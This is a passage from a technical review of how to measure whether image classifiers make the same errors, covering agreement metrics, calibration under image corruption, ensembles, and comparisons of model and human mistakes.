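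$$c_{\mathrm{obs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_k q_1(k\mid x)\,q_2(k\mid x)$$

This is how often the classifiers would give the same label if each picked its labels at random according to its own probabilities. With $K$ classes, and with $\bar q_1$ and $\bar q_2$ as the average probabilities assigned to the true label, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=\bar q_1\bar q_2+\frac{(1-\bar q_1)(1-\bar q_2)}{K-1}$$

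CAPA is $(c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}})/(1-c_{\mathrm{exp}})$. If only the predicted labels are available, each one counts as having a probability of 1.

The next table shows all three measures for the example with 150 shared errors, assuming 16 classes and computing CAPA from predicted labels only. In the third row, both classifiers predict "bottle" on 70% of the images they both get wrong. In the other rows, they predict all 16 labels equally often on those images.

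| Same wrong label | Kappa | Misclassification agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 0 of 150 images | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| On 90 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| On 90, with "bottle" as a common answer | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| On all 150 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Kappa is the same in every row. The second and third rows also show how the other two measures differ. When both classifiers tend to answer "bottle", misclassification agreement subtracts the matches that come from this shared tendency. CAPA counts them, because its chance term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the classes. A researcher may want to detect such a tendency, as when ResNet-152 labelled almost everything "bottle" under strong noise, so the raw share of matching labels and the most common wrong labels are also worth reporting.

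Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found many real pairs of classifiers for which kappa and misclassification agreement differ. Pairs with high kappa but low misclassification agreement came mostly from heavily distorted images, where accuracy was low. Pairs with low kappa but high misclassification agreement mostly had high accuracy, and their agreement on labels may be calculated from very few images. For example, if two classifiers are each 95% accurate on 1,000 images and have a kappa of 0.2, both misclassify only about 12 of the same images.

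Because CAPA uses probabilities, it captures differences in confidence that the other measures miss. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two images and two labels. One model gives the first label a probability of 0.9 on the first image and 0.8 on the second, while another gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first label is correct only for the first image, so both models get the first image right and the second wrong. Kappa is 1.00, but CAPA is 0.21.

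However, CAPA also falls when the models are unsure. The first of these models would score only 0.49 against itself. This is a problem in corruption tests because classifiers tend to spread their probabilities over more labels as images become more blurred, so CAPA could fall with severity even for two identical networks. To allow for this, a researcher can compare the score for two classifiers with each one's score against itself at the same severity.

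All these measures need answers to the same images. Class-level error divergence, also from Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, does not. For each true class $i$, it takes the distribution of wrong labels, $\pi_i$, from each classifier and measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{CLED}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{JSD}\left(\pi_i^{A},\pi_i^{B}\right)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of both classifiers' combined errors that fall on images of class $i$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. If classifier A's errors on cats are 80% "dog" and 20% "bird", and classifier B's are 20% "dog" and 80% "bird", the divergence for cats is 0.28.

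This makes it possible to compare networks C and D at different noise levels chosen to give them equal accuracy, or to compare a new network with an old one for which only a table of confusions survives. However, two classifiers can confuse cats with dogs equally often but on entirely different cats, and the divergence will still be 0.

The standard way of estimating the distributions also fails when there are many classes and few images. To avoid zeros, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues add half an error to the count for every label. This adds 8 artificial errors per true class when there are 16 classes, but 500 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class. Even if A gave all 50 images of a class one wrong label and B gave them all a different wrong label, the divergence would be about 0.09 instead of 1. Researchers who use ImageNet should group its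 classes into broader ones or add much less to each count.

### What agreement can show about the mechanism

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems use the same strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list in different ways but return the same result. Even complete agreement between two classifiers cannot prove that they rely on the same features of the image.

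One reason is that some images are easy or hard for almost any classifier. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested 11 very different models on the ImageNet validation images. They classed 46.0% of the images as "trivial", because practically all the models got them right, and 11.5% as "impossible", because practically all got them wrong. Suppose two models got every trivial image right and every impossible image wrong, and each had an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the remaining 42.5%. Their kappa would be about 0.52, even though they would agree on the remaining images only by chance.

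When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa fell sharply and approached zero for many pairs of models. Part of this fall may come from how they selected the images. With only two models, removing every image on which they agree would leave only disagreements. This effect is much weaker with 11 models, but it would be safer to use one group of models to choose the images and another to measure kappa. Removing images may also discard evidence of a common mechanism, since some of them may be hard only because all the models share a weakness.

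Low agreement is easier to interpret, but it should often be compared with a kappa below 1. Meding and colleagues also trained variants of a ResNet-18, changing one thing at a time. Kappa with the original network was about 0.7 whether they changed the architecture or only allowed small random differences in the hardware's calculations. A kappa of 0.7 between two designs is therefore no evidence that they fail differently, since two training runs of one design may agree no better. Researchers should train each design several times and compare the kappas between designs with those within each design.

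When a model produces its answers partly at random, even repeated runs of the same trained model disagree. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models three times each on the same 300 images, in which they had to follow paths. Kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong answer in 41.7 to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. Any comparison between two such models should use these figures as a baseline. An ordinary image classifier normally gives the same label each time it receives the same file, so variation between training runs matters more.

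Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compared their measures of error similarity with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks represent a set of images internally. Within a dataset, pairs of models with more similar errors generally had more similar representations. The rank correlations were strong on average, but weaker when the researchers pooled the datasets. The correlation is useful for screening many pairs of models, but it does not establish that any particular pair shares a mechanism.

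Two classifiers with very different decision boundaries may still agree on every test image if none lies in the regions where the boundaries differ. Kappa also ignores how far an image is from a boundary, so an image that has only just crossed it counts the same as one deep inside the wrong region. Comparing the severity at which each classifier first misclassifies each photograph would give a better idea of whether the same photographs are fragile for both.

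A researcher has to change the features in an image to learn which ones the classifiers use. Yin and colleagues did this by filtering coarse or fine detail out of the network's input images. If the same filter makes two classifiers give the same wrong labels to the same photographs, that is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a high kappa on unfiltered images.

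## What classifiers of equal accuracy get wrong

Classifiers that have the same accuracy and were trained on the same images share most of their errors on clean photographs. Changing the random seed or the architecture has only a modest effect on which photographs a classifier gets wrong, while changing the training data can have a large one. Researchers mostly don't know whether this also holds for damaged photographs.

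In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with each of 50 other networks whose ImageNet accuracy was between 74 and 78%. For each pair, they counted the images that only one of the two networks labelled correctly. If the networks' errors were unrelated, about 36% of images would meet this condition. They also averaged the two networks' outputs to form an ensemble. The kappas in the table are calculated from the other figures, taking 76.5% as the accuracy of the first ResNet-50.

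| Second network | Main difference from the first | Accuracy (%) | Only one right (%) | Kappa | Ensemble accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.2 | 8.5 | 0.76 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | Architecture | 75.6 | 10.8 | 0.70 | 77.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.60 | 78.9 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6 | 12.8 | 0.65 | 78.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, more labelled photographs | 77.9 | 12.5 | 0.65 | 79.7 |
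| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 75.7 | 16.9 | 0.54 | 80.4 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Objective and data | 76.6 | 21.4 | 0.40 | 83.2 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 75.5 | 23.0 | 0.37 | 83.4 |

ALIGN, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. "Zero-shot" means that the model had no training on ImageNet labels.

### A new seed

Two ResNet-50s that differ only in their starting weights have nearly the same accuracy, yet only one of them is right on about 4,250 of the 50,000 validation images, or 8.5%. That is therefore the baseline here for comparing two designs. Meding and colleagues saw similar differences within a single training run. From one pass through the training data to the next, a ResNet-18 switched between right and wrong on an average of 12.4% of the images, although its accuracy usually changed very little.

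### A new architecture

The figures for the 17 networks that differed from the ResNet-50 in architecture ranged from 10.3 to 14.7% and averaged 11.7%. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 differed most. Changing only the training settings of a ResNet produced figures from 8.5 to 11.3%, so some changes in training settings matter as much as some changes in architecture.

These results nearly match the kappas of about 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found for their ResNet-18 variants. Their alternative architecture was DenseNet-121, which also has a kappa of 0.70 in the table, compared with 0.76 for a new seed. A design less similar to the ResNets, such as a transformer, shows a clearer difference.

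Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used altered images instead. They tested 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets, with 16 broad categories and three kinds of image:

- line drawings made with an edge detector (160 images)
- black silhouettes (160 images)
- cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another (1,280 images)

In all three tests, the CNNs agreed with one another more than the ten human observers did. On cue-conflict images, for example, kappa averaged 0.33 between people and was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system. CNNs from the same family agreed more on average than CNNs from different families, but the highest kappa, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings.

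These tests cover images on which CNNs do badly. DenseNet-121 was right on 24% of the line drawings and ResNet-18 on 20%. Because there are only 160 drawings, the kappa between the two models is uncertain by about ±0.1. In the cue-conflict test, only the shape counts as the right answer, so CNNs fail together because they all rely on texture. This similarity is real, but images chosen to expose it may overstate how similar CNNs are in general. The images also have no severity levels, so these tests do not measure whether agreement rises or falls with severity.

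### Images that are easy or hard for every model

High agreement may depend more on the photographs than on the networks, since the 11 models that Meding and colleagues compared were either all right or all wrong on more than half of the ImageNet validation images. They found the same pattern in 13 variants of ResNet-18 with an average accuracy of 69%. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the images were equally difficult and the errors independent, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% and all wrong on almost none.

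Wrong labels in the dataset explain only a small part of this. Eight people examined 300 of the images, and their answers suggest other causes. Models averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. They averaged 61% when the object appeared normally and 34% when its position, size or viewpoint was very unusual.

Trivial and impossible images raise kappa, so the agreement between CNNs is weaker evidence of a shared method than it first appears. But the images alone do not guarantee high agreement. The zero-shot models in the table were tested on the same validation images, and their kappas with ResNet-50 were only 0.37 and 0.40. The count of trivial and impossible images could also hide a model with unusual errors, because it includes images on which one of the 11 models differs from the rest.

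Different classifiers also fail on many of the same cases outside ImageNet. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten classifiers that label each pixel of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light. Of the pixels that at least one classifier mislabeled, 30% were mislabeled by seven or more. In one run, all ten mislabeled the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two classes, and they mislabeled 1,156 of these with all five seeds tested. The classifiers differed considerably in overall performance, so the study does not compare classifiers of equal accuracy.

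### A new objective or new data

SimCLR first learns without labels, by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, and then trains further on the ImageNet labels. Its figure of 12.8% falls within the range for networks that differ in architecture. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that networks' errors diverge least when only the seed changes, and increasingly more when the settings, architecture, objective or data change, in that order. The evidence supports placing the seed first and the data last, but the objective's place rests on two networks, one of which also differs in architecture.

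Training against attacks also changes the objective. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that ImageNet networks trained this way had very similar internal representations but often gave different predictions. By three of the four measures used, the representations were even more similar on the images where predictions differed, so similar representations are not reliable evidence that networks will give the same predictions.

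The largest differences come from models trained on images and text from the web. Their training objective and data both differ from those of the other models, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. More data alone does not seem to be enough to produce differences this large, since ViT-S/16, which was trained on a larger set of labelled ImageNet photographs, differs from ResNet-50 no more than some other architectures do.

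Training a linear classifier on CLIP-L's features with ImageNet labels removes part of the difference between its errors and ResNet-50's. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did this, CLIP-L's accuracy rose to 85.0%, and its kappa with ResNet-50 rose from 0.40 to about 0.48. Unequal accuracy lowers the highest kappa that two models can reach, so the higher accuracy does not explain the rise in kappa.

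The models also specialised, with CLIP-S doing better on classes of human-made objects and ResNet-50 on classes from nature. Each was usually more confident on the images that only it got right, but two ResNet-50s with different seeds showed no such pattern.

*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) looked for the images on which newer models diverge. For each photograph, it compared CLIP's list of the 50 most similar training images with the lists from DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K. Classifiers built on the three models were all correct on 68.3% of photographs whose lists overlapped by at least 40%, but on only 24.1% of those whose lists overlapped by less than 10%. Photographs with little overlap may be harder to classify, so this does not show that different representations cause the errors.

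### Naming the type of mistake

Two classifiers can fail on different photographs for the same apparent reason. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) labelled all 50,000 validation images to help identify such reasons. An annotator compared each image with three typical images of its class, marked which of 16 factors set it apart, and described the difference in words. The factors include pose, background, colour, texture, size, lighting and whether something blocks the object. Because annotators marked pose and background for about 80% of images, the researchers used the written descriptions to choose one main factor for each image.

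The error ratio compares a classifier's errors on images with a given factor to its errors overall:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{factor}}}{1-\mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{overall}}}$$

A classifier that mislabels 20% of all images and 42% of those with unusual texture has an error ratio of 2.1 for texture. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for texture, blocked objects and unusual subcategories (such as a rare breed) were between 2.0 and 2.1.

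Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found similar types of failure across 2,200 models, regardless of architecture, objective or amount of training data. Models with similar overall accuracy also had similar accuracy on each factor. This is compatible with the low kappas for CLIP and ALIGN, because two models can each fail on 40% of the images with unusual texture without failing on the same ones.

The typical images were chosen using a ResNet-50, so that model partly determines what counts as unusual. Only one person annotated each image. Models do worst on the factors for which ImageNet's own labels are least reliable, so some of their "mistakes" may be correct answers.

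### Two designs, each trained in two ways

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compares a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer of about the same size. One version of each learned from labelled ImageNet photographs (supervised training), and another learned from images and captions, as CLIP does. The two architectures have nearly equal clean accuracy when trained the same way, but clean accuracy differs by almost 20 points between the two training methods.

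They also measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_i$ by confidence and average the gaps:

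$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i\frac{|B_i|}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\right|$$

Suppose 600 predictions average 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, while another 400 average 60% confidence and 65% accuracy. The ECE is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$. It does not show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

| | Supervised ViT | Supervised ConvNeXt | CLIP ViT | CLIP ConvNeXt |
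|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 85.5 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet-X error ratio | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| ECE, clean photographs | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.073 | 0.085 |
| ECE, art and other renditions | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Accuracy at 112 pixels a side (%) | 69.5 | 78.1 | 39.1 | 51.5 |
| Accuracy with the image enlarged 3 times (%) | 54.8 | 68.5 | 36.1 | 33.3 |

The CLIP models have lower error ratios, which Vishniakov and colleagues attribute to more diverse training data. But the ratio favours inaccurate models, because its maximum falls as overall error rises. The maximum is about 3 for a model that mislabels a third of all images and almost 7 for one that mislabels 14.5%. The error rate on these harder images, which is the ratio multiplied by the overall error, is about 41% for the CLIP ConvNeXt and 21% for the supervised one. Larger CLIP models with 75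 to 79% accuracy had ratios between 1.26 and 1.33, closer to those of the supervised models.

Vishniakov and colleagues plotted their ImageNet-C results but gave no numbers. Averaged over all their robustness tests, which also include sketches and new photographs, ConvNeXt and ViT did about equally well. They did report numbers for image size. The supervised ConvNeXt's lead over the ViT grew from 1.2 points to 3.0, 7.7 and 13.7 as the image was enlarged 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times and cropped to its centre. The two CLIP models stayed within 3 points of each other in the same test, but at low resolution the CLIP ConvNeXt led by 12.4 points. Part of that gap may arise because the ViT has to adjust its position information to the new image size.

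### Wrong labels under heavy damage

The clearest example of predictions collapsing into a few classes is still the old ResNet-152 that labelled almost everything "bottle" under strong noise. It is unclear how often current models do this and at what severity. Researchers could find out from the share $q_k$ of images that receive each label $k$:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k\right)$$

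The effective number of labels in use is 16 if a classifier uses 16 labels equally often, and about 4.2 if it assigns "bottle" to 70% of images and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15.

Such a collapse also makes kappa misleading. If two networks each give every image a single label in a test with 16 equally common classes, both are right on 6.25% of images. Kappa is 1 if both always answer "bottle", but −0.07 if one always answers "bottle" and the other "dog". Because the value depends only on whether the two networks fall back on the same label, researchers should report the effective number of labels beside kappa at high severity.

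A correct answer at high severity can also be accidental. Some wrong answers move towards the right label under strong corruption, and *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* attributes this to unstable predictions rather than real correction.

### Confidence as severity rises

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), which found that corruption worsens calibration as well as accuracy, and that good calibration on clean images did not usually predict good calibration on corrupted ones. But in the 2021 paper's own experiments, larger models, and newer designs such as vision transformers, stayed better calibrated as the images moved further from the training data.

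Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six models on 19 corruptions at all five severity levels. Calibration error rose steadily with severity for ResNet, ViT and Swin, but fell for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The last three were underconfident on clean images, and accuracy fell faster than confidence as the damage increased, which brought the two closer together. Their lower calibration error therefore does not mean that they recognise damage better.

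The same process can make temperature scaling, a standard correction, harmful. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean images. It lowered ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raises an underconfident model's confidence at every severity, including levels where confidence was already about right. It increased EVA's calibration error by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5.

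The ConvNeXt tested by Hekler and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.094 on clean images, while the supervised ConvNeXt tested by Vishniakov and colleagues had an error of 0.025. Both classified about 86% of images correctly. The two studies group predictions into bins differently, but a gap this large probably comes mainly from differences between the trained models. Calibration therefore depends on the particular trained network, and the name of the architecture is a poor guide to it.

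Rankings can also change with the corruption. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite pictures. At level 3, Swin-Tiny had an ECE of 0.09 under both cloud and motion blur. This made it the best calibrated model under cloud but only average under motion blur, where ViT-L/16 had an ECE of 0.04. Under sensor noise at the same level, the rank correlation between the models' clean and corrupted accuracy was 0.05. Average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 15%, so many of the models may have been too close to chance to rank.

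Calibration and accuracy can fail separately. *CRS-Bench* (2026) measured how much corruption reduced medical image encoders' ability to separate the classes and how much it worsened their calibration. Across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the correlation between the two declines was 0.63. On one set of skin images, two encoders still separated the classes well, but their calibration error rose by about 0.1. A doctor who relied on the predicted probabilities would be misled, even though the models still ranked the cases sensibly.

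The confidence a model states in words may hardly change as images become more corrupted. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4V and two other vision-language models and found that their stated confidence stayed fairly stable as accuracy fell. Calibration error grew with severity for every model and corruption tested.

Low confidence can still serve as a warning. The classifier in *Predicted Class Correction* can return several labels, or none if no score passes its threshold. The last column of the table is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

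| ImageNet-C images | True label returned (%) | No label returned (%) | Only wrong labels returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, level 5 | 74.6 | 10.3 | 15.1 |
| Defocus blur, level 3 | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Contrast, level 3 | 60.0 | 17.1 | 22.9 |
| Contrast, level 5 | 5.3 | 75.7 | 19.0 |

At the highest level of contrast loss, the threshold filters out most failures because the classifier rarely gives any label a high enough score. Under defocus blur at level 3, the classifier gets far more images right but also makes slightly more mistakes with scores above the threshold.

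### The missing comparison

None of the three studies below measures whether equally accurate classifiers fail on the same images as corruption becomes more severe. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the errors of models with matched accuracy image by image, but only on clean photographs. Hekler and colleagues covered every severity level of ImageNet-C, but measured accuracy and calibration rather than which images fail. Xu and colleagues measured both kappa and agreement on wrong labels across levels of distortion, but they compared models with people.

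None of these studies measures how the overlap in errors between accuracy-matched models changes with severity. It could rise, because some photographs become too damaged for any model to classify, or fall, because models that rely on different details lose them at different rates. Researchers could start by running the networks used by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues on ImageNet-C, matching accuracy again at each level, and comparing the kappas between designs with those between seeds.

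### When a second model helps

A second model is useful if it correctly labels images that the first mislabels. The ResNet-50 in the first table mislabels 23.5% of clean images. A copy trained with a different random seed correctly labels about 17% of those images, while zero-shot ALIGN correctly labels about 47%, although it is slightly less accurate overall.

An ensemble has to choose between the two answers without access to the correct label. With the second seed, at least one network is right on about 80.6% of images, and averaging their outputs gives 77.3% accuracy. With ALIGN, the figures are 87.5% and 83.4%. Averaging works well here partly because each model tends to be more confident on images that only it classifies correctly.

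Combining a model with a weaker one can raise accuracy if their errors differ enough. Adding ALIGN (75.5% accuracy) to an EfficientNet-B3 (80.9%) gave 84.9%, but adding the ResNet-50 to a model with 90.2% accuracy lowered the result to 89.0%. When one model is much better, the weaker one has few errors to correct and can override many correct predictions.

A developer can instead keep the second model as a check and send photographs to a person when the two disagree. The check misses an error only when both models give the same wrong label. The two ResNet-50 seeds are both wrong on 19.4% of images, while the ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both wrong on 12.5%, so the check can miss fewer errors with ALIGN. However, using ALIGN also sends more photographs to a person, because it disagrees with the ResNet-50 on at least 23% of images, compared with at least 8.5% for the two seeds.

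These gains are for clean images and may not carry over to corrupted ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model before averaging, but a temperature chosen on clean images can leave a model overconfident under heavy corruption, which gives its wrong answers too much weight. The best partner may also depend on the type of corruption. Training on noise helps with noisy images but hurts in fog, so a system that could recognise the corruption would gain by switching between a noise-trained network and an ordinary one. A developer choosing a backup for fog can run both models on the same foggy photographs at each severity level and count the images that the main model gets wrong and the backup gets right.

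## Comparing the failures of models and people

When several classifiers mislabel the same damaged photograph, the damage may have hidden the object, or the classifiers may share a weakness. People's answers can help to distinguish these explanations. If most people also give the same wrong answer, the picture is probably misleading.

People can also recognise objects through unfamiliar kinds of damage, which sets a demanding standard for models. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a carnival parade, where someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise the objects behind it. Many of the distortions in their 2018 experiments were new to the observers, who still often recognised the objects. It is therefore possible to cope with many kinds of damage without training on each one.

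### Running a fair test

A fair test gives people and networks the same distorted images and the same choice of answers. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than one hundred dog breeds, which few people can tell apart, so Geirhos and colleagues grouped some of the classes into 16 everyday categories, such as "dog", "chair" and "boat". Observers clicked on one of the 16 after each image. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as the answer.

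Viewing time also affects the comparison, because the human brain has many feedback connections that let it process an image more than once, while the networks in the study processed each image in a single forward pass. Geirhos and colleagues therefore showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of patterned noise to limit the effect of feedback.

The rule for converting probabilities for 1,000 ImageNet classes into probabilities for 16 broader categories can affect the result. Suppose one category contains 100 classes and another contains two. If heavy damage leads a network to give every class the same probability, adding them up gives the large category 50 times the probability of the small one. Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities in their tests on LAION-C, the benchmark of artificial distortions. Averaging removes this bias but can create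 another. If the network gives the large category a total probability of 90% and the small one 5%, the averages are 0.9% and 2.5%, so the small category scores higher. Comparisons with people are therefore worth checking under both rules.

### From a human lead to parity

Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human answers in twelve experiments, most with five or six observers, and compared them with those of ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better on low contrast and phase noise, and better by a wider margin on uniform noise, blur, rotation and several other distortions.

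As the images got worse, people also kept spreading their answers fairly evenly across the 16 categories, while all three networks increasingly favoured a few. The entropy of people's answers stayed fairly close to the maximum of 4 bits, which an observer reaches by using every category equally often. Choosing labels at random according to a network's probabilities would spread its answers more evenly, but Geirhos and colleagues found that this greatly reduced accuracy.

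By 2021, the gap in accuracy had narrowed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people with newer models on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images, using 85,120 answers from 90 participants. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy. On some sets, they also agreed more closely with people about individual images. But according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, people's errors still agreed far more with other people's than with the models'. This difference in agreement remained when Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data with confidence intervals.

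Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LAION-C with 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to answer, so the brief display of the 2018 study cannot explain their errors. The practice images had different distortions from the test images, but each person then saw 300 images with the same distortion and may have got used to it, which the networks could not do.

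The table compares these people with EVA-G, a very large vision transformer that had the highest overall accuracy of the models listed. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the five severity levels.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
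| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

EVA-G leads overall only because of the last three distortions. The best person did better than EVA-G on the first three, although another large transformer, EVA02-L, beat the best person on vertical lines and came within a point on glitched images. The "best person" in the bottom row is a composite, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. Most of the smaller networks did worse than people. Of the 16 dedicated vision models listed, seven beat the average person and four beat the composite best person.

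Kappa between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models on other images. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Kappa is weak evidence for this in their study, though the conclusion may be right. EVA-G and the average person differ so much in accuracy on the luminance checkerboard that their kappa on that distortion could not exceed 0.06. But Li and colleagues also compared each model with the full list of human answers, which pools easy and hard images and so tends to raise kappa. They had only one human answer per image, so they could not measure how well people agree with one another.

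### Severity measured by human accuracy

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues set severity by how far human accuracy falls, because the usual levels are not comparable across distortions. They used 14 of the 17 image sets from the 2021 study.

They first convert each person's accuracy $a$ to a logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, because accuracies near 100% are bunched together. The severity of a distortion at a given strength is then Glass's delta, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

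$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\mathrm{distorted}}-\bar l_{\mathrm{undistorted}}}{s_{\mathrm{undistorted}}}$$

Here $\bar l$ is the mean logit and $s$ is the standard deviation between people on undistorted images. For those images, the mean was 2.14 (an accuracy of 89.5%) and the standard deviation was 0.28.

Suppose four people label 66%, 70%, 72% and 76% of some blurred images correctly. Their logits are 0.66, 0.85, 0.94 and 1.15, with a mean of 0.90, so $\Delta=(0.90-2.14)/0.28=-4.4$. Other accuracies give these scores:

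| Human accuracy (%) | 89.5 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 25 | 6.25 (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −7.6 | −11.6 | −17.3 |

$\Delta$ ranks conditions exactly as the mean logit does, because every condition has the same baseline and divisor. Its advantage is that it puts all the distortions on one scale. For example, people found one strength of blur about as hard as one strength of a filter that removes coarse patterns, although the pictures look very different.

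Xu and colleagues scored 65 conditions, each a distortion at one strength. Human accuracy differed significantly from the undistorted baseline in all but seven, and was significantly above chance in 54. A statistical model that looks for clusters divided the scores into four regimes:

- **Reference:** undistorted or barely distorted images
- **Near-OOD:** moderate losses of accuracy (OOD stands for out-of-distribution)
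- **Far-OOD:** severe losses, with accuracy still above chance
- **Extreme-OOD:** accuracy at chance

They left the extreme regime out of the comparison with models, because people's errors there have almost nothing in common.

When images were mildly damaged, people agreed fairly well on which ones were hard, and often gave the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild damage makes certain images look like a particular other thing, so several people make the same mistake. Under severe damage, errors varied more from person to person. Low contrast was an exception, because people still agreed closely on which images they could recognise, though hardly at all on the wrong labels.

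The difficulty of a condition also predicted people's confusions between categories better than the type of distortion did. Part of this effect may come from the measure, class-level error divergence, which adds artificial errors to the counts. When people make few real errors, the artificial ones make any two mildly distorted conditions look alike.

### Which models make human-like errors

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models: 13 CNNs, nine in a vision transformer group, and nine image-text models, including several versions of CLIP. For each model and condition, they averaged two measures of agreement with people, kappa and misclassification agreement, then divided the result by the same average for people compared with one another. If a model averages 0.25 with people and people average 0.40 with one another, the model's score is 0.63.

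Image-text models had the most consistently human-like errors. Under mild damage, they and the CNNs both had higher kappa with people than the transformers did. Under severe damage, the transformers caught up with the image-text models, and both had higher kappa than the CNNs, whose kappa approached zero under heavy blur and heavy uniform noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

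These averages combine distortions that gave different results. Even when blur was mild, transformers had a higher kappa with people than CNNs did. Under mild uniform noise, CNNs matched people particularly well, both in which images they got wrong and in which wrong labels they gave.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether related models share a profile of agreement with people across distortions. They listed each model's kappa and misclassification agreement for every distortion and measured the distances between these lists. A permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times, showed how often chance alone would make models in the same group look so similar:

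| Groups compared | p-value, mild damage | p-value, severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs, transformers and image-text models | 0.001 | below 0.0005 |
| Families of CNN (such as VGG and ResNet) | 0.005 | below 0.0005 |
| Families of transformer (such as ViT and Swin) | 0.336 | 0.057 |
| Families of image-text model | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Models from the same broad group have similar profiles, especially under severe damage. CNN families also differ from one another. The test found no reliable difference between transformer families, but it included so few transformers that it could easily have missed one.

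Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show that architecture causes the similarity. The image-text models learned from captions and the CNNs from ImageNet labels, so the groups differ in training as well as design. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which is a CNN. The CNN group contains only VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception designs, with no modern CNN such as ConvNeXt.

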